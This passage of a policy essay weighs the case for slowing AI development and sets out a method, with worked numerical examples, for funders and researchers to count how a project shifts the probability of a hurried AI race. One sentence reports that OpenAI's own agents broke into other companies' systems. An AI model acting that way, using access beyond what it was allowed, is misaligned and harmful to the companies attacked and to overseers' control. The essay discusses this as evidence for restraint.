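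Others wanted far more than Amodei's speed limit. Representative Greg Casar said that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). As of early December 2026, both the ban and the speed limit were still proposals.

### The case against trying

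People who oppose slowing AI often say that a slowdown would put someone less careful in the lead. A campaign in the US will mostly affect American companies, and the most safety-minded of them may be the most willing to listen. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Grace replied that even a year could be valuable, because safety research would continue and governments and public opinion can change quickly. In February 2020, for example, many people changed their minds about covid within weeks. She added that if only fear of China stops the US from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. Astral Codex Ten points out that most people who discuss a complete pause want a mutual one, and estimates that the more ordinary safety demands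 would affect the race with China by perhaps 1–2%.

Those replies work for a small or shared slowdown, but Amodei's own figures show the limits of acting alone. Freedom Bunker reports him as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The extra year or two that he hoped for in September would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down or was held back. He favours tighter chip controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But without China's participation, those controls would have to work extremely well to allow a delay of years.

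**Would progress jump after a pause?** Developers would resume with more chips and ideas. The computing power available for the largest models would rise by about 17% during a six-week pause, fourfold in a year and sixteenfold in two years, at the fourfold annual growth assumed earlier. If developers could use all the added computing power immediately, the pause might not postpone advanced AI, and people would have less experience with the intermediate systems.

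This would be a serious problem for a long pause that restricted only training, but a smaller one for a pause of a few weeks. Investors would probably buy fewer chips if nobody could train larger models with them, and governments could also restrict chip production. Grace included limits on computing power among her methods, though she thought the arguments about later jumps could go either way.

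A related argument is that slowing down is more useful late than early, because researchers learn more from models that are nearly dangerous. Amodei says calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense" for this reason, and compares studying the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria. Christiano defended his early work at OpenAI in a similar way. But building support, drafting laws and developing inspections take time, so campaigning early might still be right even if pausing early isn't.

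Grace also considered whether campaigning would turn AI developers against the safety community. She quotes Steven Byrnes, who expected attempts to slow research through regulation to fail and to make researchers see safety advocates as enemies or Luddites. She answered that most researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that many already share the worry. More than 1,200 employees of the companies concerned signed the July letter, which supports her view. But they asked only for tools, and only after several alarming events. Stronger proposals have made enemies. The founder of one AI start-up said that Amodei's plan would let the leading companies write the rules and shut out everyone else.

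Campaigners can also do damage by winning with bad arguments. The reviewer who praised Grace's essay worried that the arguments getting the most attention, such as lost jobs and copyright infringement, would apply to many useful technologies. Policies based on those arguments might slow AI without affecting the most dangerous work, or might discredit the people worried about AI takeover.

The hardest objection to answer is that a warning about powerful AI can make people want to build it, as Altman thought Yudkowsky's had done. Amodei's appeals carry the same risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks the world to slow down but also says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An official in Washington or Beijing could easily remember only the second statement. Amodei also still accepts speeding up the field somewhat in return for Anthropic's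 influence on other companies, as Anthropic did in 2023. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers inadequate.

Writers can't avoid this risk entirely, because explaining why AI is dangerous requires saying that it will be powerful. But they can also make clear that whoever builds it first might not be able to control it, and that losing control would be as bad for the builder as for everyone else.

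### When a warning restrains and when it spurs

The effect of a warning depends heavily on whether its audience sees a shared danger or a prize. The physicist Leo Szilard's fear of a German atomic bomb contributed both to secrecy among physicists and to the eventual US decision to build the bomb. He urged other physicists to keep discoveries that could help Germany secret, and some sent papers to journals to establish that they had been first but asked for publication to be delayed, as Grace describes. In August 1939 he also helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible.

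AI warnings drew similarly mixed responses in 2026. The employees who signed the July letter feared a loss of control that would hurt everyone, and they asked for a way to slow down. Trump saw a contest that one country would win, so telling him that AI was even more powerful could have strengthened his reasons for refusing. In Grace's terms, he seemed to see an arms race, and a warning restrains people in that position only if it persuades them that they would probably lose too.

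Restraint is also more likely when people can see the danger in their own work. OpenAI stopped training after its own agents broke into other companies, and those break-ins were much harder to dismiss than a scenario written by somebody else. Forecasters can't arrange such incidents, and waiting for them is dangerous because the first serious one might be a catastrophe. Demonstrations and tests can bring them closer to that kind of evidence, as with the early results that led OpenAI to take extra care with Astra.

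The size of the sacrifice also matters. Anthropic could delay a model for six weeks without falling far behind, but a company that gave up a year might lose staff, customers and influence. People will accept a larger sacrifice if they can verify that their rivals are making it too. Otherwise they face the trust dilemma again, and a frightening forecast may make them hurry.

People can also act on a warning more easily if it is about something specific that they can stop doing. The biologists who worked on recombinant DNA could halt specific experiments, and Anthropic could keep a new model out of its research for 14 days. A reader who learns only that superintelligence may arrive in two years has no obvious way to prevent it, and may invest in it or join the company most likely to build it.

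## How should a funder or researcher correct leverage weights?

A warning, a delay or a safety method can change how likely a hard scenario is as well as how it would turn out, so anyone deciding what to fund has to count both effects. Leverage weights are a poor place to start because they rank scenarios, while donors choose between grants and researchers choose between projects. Of two projects aimed at the same scenario, one can raise its probability while the other lowers it.

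### A procedure for comparing actions

1. List the actions you could really take with the same money or time, including what you would do if you turned down your favourite.
2. For each action, estimate how much it would improve the outcome in each scenario, multiply by the scenario's probability, and add up the results. This gives the leverage-weighted score.
3. Work out whether the action makes the hard scenario more or less likely, and by what route. Give a low, a middle and a high figure for the shift.
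4. Calculate how large the shift would have to be to change your decision, and check whether that figure lies inside your range.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent about seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, weighed Anthropic's good and bad effects qualitatively when he took a job there. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* concludes that the good things the company is well placed to do probably outweigh its marginal role in worsening the race and shortening timelines. One of his reasons is that he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he adds that anyone trying this has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might work for regulators or universities, and others for a less careful company. He also separates the question of whether Anthropic does more good than harm from the question of whether his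 own work there would, which is sensible because he can only choose the second.

For the third step, a planner can ask whether the action gives the leading developers money, staff or computing power, whether it makes rivals afraid of falling behind, and whether it gives governments a reason or a means to slow down. The planner then subtracts whatever others would have done anyway. If people are likely to react to the action and then to each other, the planner applies the feedback multiplier to what is left.

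### Two projects

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hard scenario has a probability of 0.3 and a value of 0.4, and an easier one has a probability of 0.7 and a value of 0.7. The expected value is then 0.61. A funder can pay for one of two projects. Project A might be a safety team at a leading company, which would help most in a hurried race but also make the company's products easier to sell. Project B might be a group that designs inspections for an agreement between governments.

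| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the hard scenario | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Gain in the easier scenario | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Change in the hard scenario's probability | +0.5 points | −1 point |
| Leverage-weighted score | 0.0037 | 0.0020 |
| Full change in expected value | 0.0022 | 0.0050 |

With Project A, the expected value becomes 0.305 × 0.410 + 0.695 × 0.701, or about 0.6122. With Project B, it becomes 0.29 × 0.402 + 0.71 × 0.702, or 0.6150. B therefore raises the expected value more than twice as much as A does, even though A scores nearly twice as high under leverage weighting.

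Project A does net harm if it makes the hard scenario more than about 1.2 percentage points more likely (0.0037 divided by the 0.3 difference in value; the exact break-even rule gives nearly 1.3). A funder choosing between A and B needs a different break-even point. A's advantage over B within the scenarios is 0.0017, which a shift of about 0.6 points would cancel. So B is the better choice if it would leave the hard scenario more than about 0.6 points less likely than A would. The funder can be fairly sure that the difference is that large while being quite unsure of each project's shift.

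The choice between A and B also depends on how much worse the hard scenario is. With the same shifts, B is the better choice if the easier scenario is worth at least 0.12 more than the hard one. A funder who thinks a hurried race would turn out almost as well as a slow one should choose A.

A is still worth funding once projects as good as B have run out. If the funder could afford both A and B and their effects simply added up, the total gain would be 0.0072, compared with 0.0050 for B alone. Funding a second project as good as B instead of A would bring the total to 0.0100.

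The same test works for careers. In Levin's calculation for Multiplier, a student did better to start work at once than to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. He counted only the good done by an entry-level policy job. On his figures, the degree would be the better choice if scenario-shift harm cancelled more than 60% of the value of those first two years' work, assuming that the later work did no such harm. Harm that large is unlikely for a job at a regulator, but less so for one drafting speeches about beating China.

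### Is one actor too small to count?

One grant or career usually has only a tiny effect on which scenario happens, but the good it does within a scenario is tiny too. Whether the scenario-shift effect matters depends on the ratio between the two, as in the break-even rule. Many people leave this effect out because they can't believe that one grant or career changes when advanced AI arrives or whether states race. But a planner who dismissed both effects for being small would have no reason to do the project.

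That ratio is reassuring for many people. The research team from the invented example raised the chance of avoiding takeover in the 2027 scenario by 0.03 percentage points, and bringing AI forward by a little under two days would cancel that benefit. Suppose the team has five members, and 100,000 people worldwide push AI forward. If the five sped up AI as much as five ordinary developers do, a year of their work would bring it forward by about 26 minutes. That is roughly a hundredth of the time that would cancel the benefit, so the team can ignore the effect. It is so small because few people work on safety and many build AI, so one more person makes a much larger difference to safety work than to AI development.

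The team would have to worry if its results were worth a hundred times as much to AI developers as its members' ordinary labour, which sometimes happens. Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own work is well over the team's limit, although that work may also have done more good than theirs. People who start companies, release popular products or persuade governments to race can also affect the probabilities far out of proportion to their number.

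### Thresholds, imitation and shared reasoning

Some effects happen only once a threshold is reached. Suppose a government will start a crash programme once enough experts have warned it that a rival is ahead, and that the programme would make the hard scenario 10 points more likely. If the number of warnings needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000, each warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the programme, so it adds 0.01 points on average. If 95 experts have already spoken and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 96 to 110, the next warning adds about 0.7 points. If the next expert knows that it would take 900, their warning adds almost nothing. A small act can therefore still do harm, but estimating how much requires knowing roughly how near the threshold is.

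Prominent actors have a larger effect because others follow them. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he did "expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace", as Sloan reported in *Pacing consensus* (2026). If he is right, a slowdown at a leading company is worth more because its example adds to the delay.

Rivals may copy only part of a project, and then imitation can affect the choice. If they copied everything, the good and the harm would grow together, and imitation would hardly matter. Suppose Project A belongs to a famous company, and three rivals respond by expanding just as fast without adding any safety staff. The shift grows from 0.5 points to 2, while the benefit within the scenarios stays the same. Project A's effect changes from a gain of 0.0022 to a loss of 0.0021.

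Many people may also make the same choice without copying each other, because they have read the same arguments. Suppose several funders each receive a proposal like Project A. Each project adds half a percentage point to the hard scenario's probability, but the projects partly duplicate each other's work. Four of them therefore do only twice as much good within the scenarios as one, and nine do only three times as much.

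| Funders who say yes | Total change in expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0022 |
| 2 | +0.0024 |
| 4 | +0.0018 |
| 9 | −0.0012 |
| 25 | −0.0134 |

A funder who assumes that nobody else will say yes always calculates a gain of 0.0022. If nine funders do this at the same time, they make things worse. If they decided one after another and could see earlier grants, the third would see that its own grant would do slight harm and decline, so judging the act alone would be enough. When funders decide at the same time or in secret, each should also judge the policy by asking what would happen if everyone with this proposal and these reasons said yes. The best result here is for two of them to fund it, and they can arrange that only by talking to each other.

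The AI company Conjecture used this argument against Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), objecting that small accelerations like his would quickly add up if every safety researcher reasoned as he did. But the benefits would add up too, so the objection succeeds only if the harm grows faster than the benefits, as it does in the table. The harm probably grows faster when many teams are improving the same method, but probably not when they are working on different problems.

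Conjecture also points out that one group can advance AI without asking anyone else, so groups will do this more often than they should. Suppose ten groups could each carry out a project that would do harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. A group that finds itself alone in thinking a project worthwhile therefore has some reason to suspect it is mistaken.

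Policy reasoning asks what would happen if everyone made the same choice, but "everyone" should cover only people who share the planner's reasoning or follow the planner's example. For a safety funder, that might mean a dozen other funders but not the Chinese government. Carlsmith responds to the argument that Anthropic should shut down because it would be best if every developer did. He notes that some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. They neither copy Anthropic nor reason as it does, so Anthropic's choice is no evidence of what they will do.

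### The case for leaving the effect out

The best defence of ordinary leverage weighting is that a bad estimate of how an action changes a scenario's probability can be worse than no estimate. These changes are hard to estimate, people can easily rationalise whatever figure suits them, and often nobody knows whether the change is good or bad.

Estimates of the same event's impact vary a lot. When news came out that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano thought such estimates were generally too high, because people credited huge effects to OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and much else, and these effects added up to far more than AI investment could have varied.

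His complaint suggests a useful check, though a reply in the thread showed that it needs care. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If AI investment typically ends up $100 billion above or below what people expected, a hundred independent causes could each have moved it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Habryka's figure of $10 billion for ChatGPT therefore passes the check. Two causes of $80 billion each would not, because 2 × 80² is more than 100².

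The direction of the shift can be just as uncertain. Holding back RLHF might only have hidden AI's abilities until they caught up more abruptly. Christiano adds in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he would much rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a cheap first system leaves more room for sudden scaling. He thinks such effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by holding back RLHF.

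Conjecture answers that using up the hidden abilities of existing models itself advances AI. For a few years, only a small circle knew that a language model answers better if it writes out its reasoning first. Once the trick became public, companies trained their models to do it, and the models improved a lot. Conjecture also warns that a small step early in a period of exponential growth can bring disaster much sooner. That is doubtful for a one-off step. With computing power growing fourfold a year, a single 1% improvement makes every later level arrive about two and a half days sooner, whether the improvement comes early or late. The effect would be larger if the improvement attracted investors who then raised the growth rate, as Habryka thinks ChatGPT did.

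Even pure safety research could make a bad scenario more likely. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that without regulation, cautious companies adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. This is plausible for methods that slow development, but RLHF made products better, so a company that adopted it didn't fall behind. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes another way safety research could backfire. A cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies won't sell, so its maker has to fix it or give up. Research that removes the visible failures but leaves a hidden catastrophic one could allow the maker to sell a dangerous system.

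These are good reasons to use wide ranges, but not to center every range on zero. Expected value is almost linear in the shift, so a planner who cares about expected value needs only the average shift. A shift that is equally likely to be +2 points or −1 point counts the same as a certain shift of +0.5 points. Leaving the effect out is right only when the average is close to zero, and being unsure how big the effect is doesn't mean it is as likely to help as to harm.

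Uncertainty about how a project changes a scenario's probability can matter even when the average change is zero. Suppose Project A is equally likely to make the hard scenario 3 points more likely or 3 points less likely. Its expected value is still 0.0037. But a funder who could find out first would fund it only in the good case, which would raise the expected gain to 0.0062. The information would be worth about two thirds as much as the project. The funder often can't get it, but might learn how rival companies or governments would react by talking to a few people there.

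Rationalisation is the hardest of the three problems. Conjecture argues that people gain money, prestige and publications by advancing AI, so clever arguments for doing it will appear faster than the replies. It wants an overwhelming case before anyone advances AI for the sake of safety, much as most people would before accepting that a theft was justified. But leaving out the scenario-shift effect doesn't address this worry, because it assumes that the harm is zero, which is the figure someone who wanted to join a race would choose.

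People can also rationalise in the other direction, by imagining a large harm from any project they dislike or find frightening. Outsiders can rarely tell reasoning from rationalisation. One reader thought Carlsmith's post fully justified not working at Anthropic, even though he then took the job. Another thought Carlsmith and his critic simply disagreed about how strong the objections were.

Carlsmith arranged his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see his shares in it lose their value. He also agreed in advance that he could write freely about anything except his work there, and he would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. Funders can take similar precautions by writing down their range and break-even point before they talk to the applicant, and by asking someone who gains nothing from the grant to estimate the shift separately.

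### Break-even tests

A planner with rough estimates can check whether the decision stays the same across their whole range, prefer actions that help in every scenario, or follow fixed rules against certain kinds of harm.

The break-even test works best when the estimated range falls clearly on one side of the limit. If a funder thinks Project A would add between 0.1 and 0.6 points to the hard scenario's probability, the whole range is well below the limit of 1.2 points, and researching the exact figure further would waste time.

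It also guards against overrating prevention. Axios reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed slowing research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040. If success would cut the hard scenario's probability from 30% to 5%, it would be worth 0.075 in the two-scenario example, about 33 times as much as Project A. But a grant to the campaign would have to raise the campaign's chance of success by 3 percentage points to match Project A, and by nearly 7 to match Project B. Few single grants could raise the chance of a worldwide agreement that much.

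The test shows only that the decision is close when the break-even point falls in the middle of the range. It can also mislead when the model omits something important, as it would if the funder had thought only about dates and ignored how the delay would be enforced. If enforcement took a powerful global authority that reduced the easier scenario's value from 0.70 to 0.65, success would be worth 0.0275 instead of 0.075. The campaign would then have to raise its chance of success by about 8 percentage points to match Project A.

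### Actions that help in every scenario

Some planners avoid the calculation by looking for work that would be useful whatever happened. Such work can still make the hard scenario more likely, as the chip plants on Clark's "no regret" list can. Project A, for example, improves both scenarios but does net harm if it makes the hard one 1.5 points more likely. The test should therefore also require that the work doesn't make the hard scenario more likely. Project B meets both conditions.

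Helping to build an AI safety community in China might be a real example. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor think this work is more valuable on longer timelines, because it takes years and China is more likely to be in the lead by then. But it could also do some good earlier, and it might make a race less likely if it gave Chinese officials advisers whom both sides trusted. A planner who focused almost entirely on 2027 would rank it low.

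Ord's *Broad Timelines*, also published by Forethought, recommends judging the community's whole portfolio as well as each person's choice. He suggests being less willing to compromise one's values to please the current leaders of companies and governments, since others may be in charge by 2035. This advice also helps when acting on a scenario changes how likely it is. A group that supports talk of an AI race to win over today's administration may gain little lasting influence, while the rivals it alarmed keep building AI.

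Robust work is a poor choice when it is robust only because it does very little. A project that added 0.0005 to the value of both scenarios without changing their probabilities would be perfectly safe, but worth only a tenth as much as Project B. In policy, there may also be no good compromise. Someone who expects AI in two years might try to advise the present government, while someone who expects it in twenty might first spend a decade becoming an expert. Trying to do half of each could fail at both.

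### Fixed rules

A side-constraint is a rule that a planner follows without recalculating each time, such as "don't help a leading developer pull further ahead" or "don't argue for a policy by saying we must beat China". Such rules are useful for harms that are hard to measure and tempting to excuse. They are also useful for people whom others copy, since rivals can see and imitate a simple rule more easily than a private calculation.

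A rule against race talk in particular makes sense. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that if two countries face a trust dilemma, a country can make cooperation more likely by showing that it is ready to do its part. One speech about a race hardly changes the chance of cooperation, so a planner who judged each speech separately would nearly always decide that the next one was harmless.

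Rules against speeding up AI have a worse record, because people apply them too broadly. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that nearly all "individual withdrawal" is counterproductive. By this it means people worried about AI avoiding the field or keeping safety research to themselves for fear of shortening timelines. The example of the invented research team supports this argument for ordinary researchers, who would give up a year's useful work to delay AI by less than half an hour. The argument is much weaker for someone about to found a new leading company.

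Christiano adds that it seems unwise to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn voters against new ones. Carlsmith agrees that parts of the safety community have been too careful to avoid speeding up AI, though he sees arguments on both sides. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. For example, a researcher could refuse to train a more capable model than anyone else has, but still publish methods that make existing models safer.

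Two good rules can also conflict. Carlsmith warns that many ways of restraining AI internationally would concentrate power, because somebody has to decide who may build what and enforce the decision. A planner who had promised neither to feed a race nor to help concentrate power might be unable to support or oppose an international agreement. A company that slows down on its own avoids much of this problem, since it needs no central authority, but the delay lasts only as long as its lead over competitors. When the rules conflict, the planner has to go back to the estimates and compare how much each option would change the chance of a race with how much it would change the chance of a power grab.

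A rule is also useless if the company that adopted it drops it when keeping it requires sacrifices. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic was genuinely reluctant to push the frontier in its early years and made sacrifices to avoid doing so, but the company later changed course. He notes some evidence that early investors took this reluctance as a commitment. A funder who relies on a company's rule should ask who could enforce it, and should estimate the grant's scenario-shift effect as if the company might abandon the rule in a close race.
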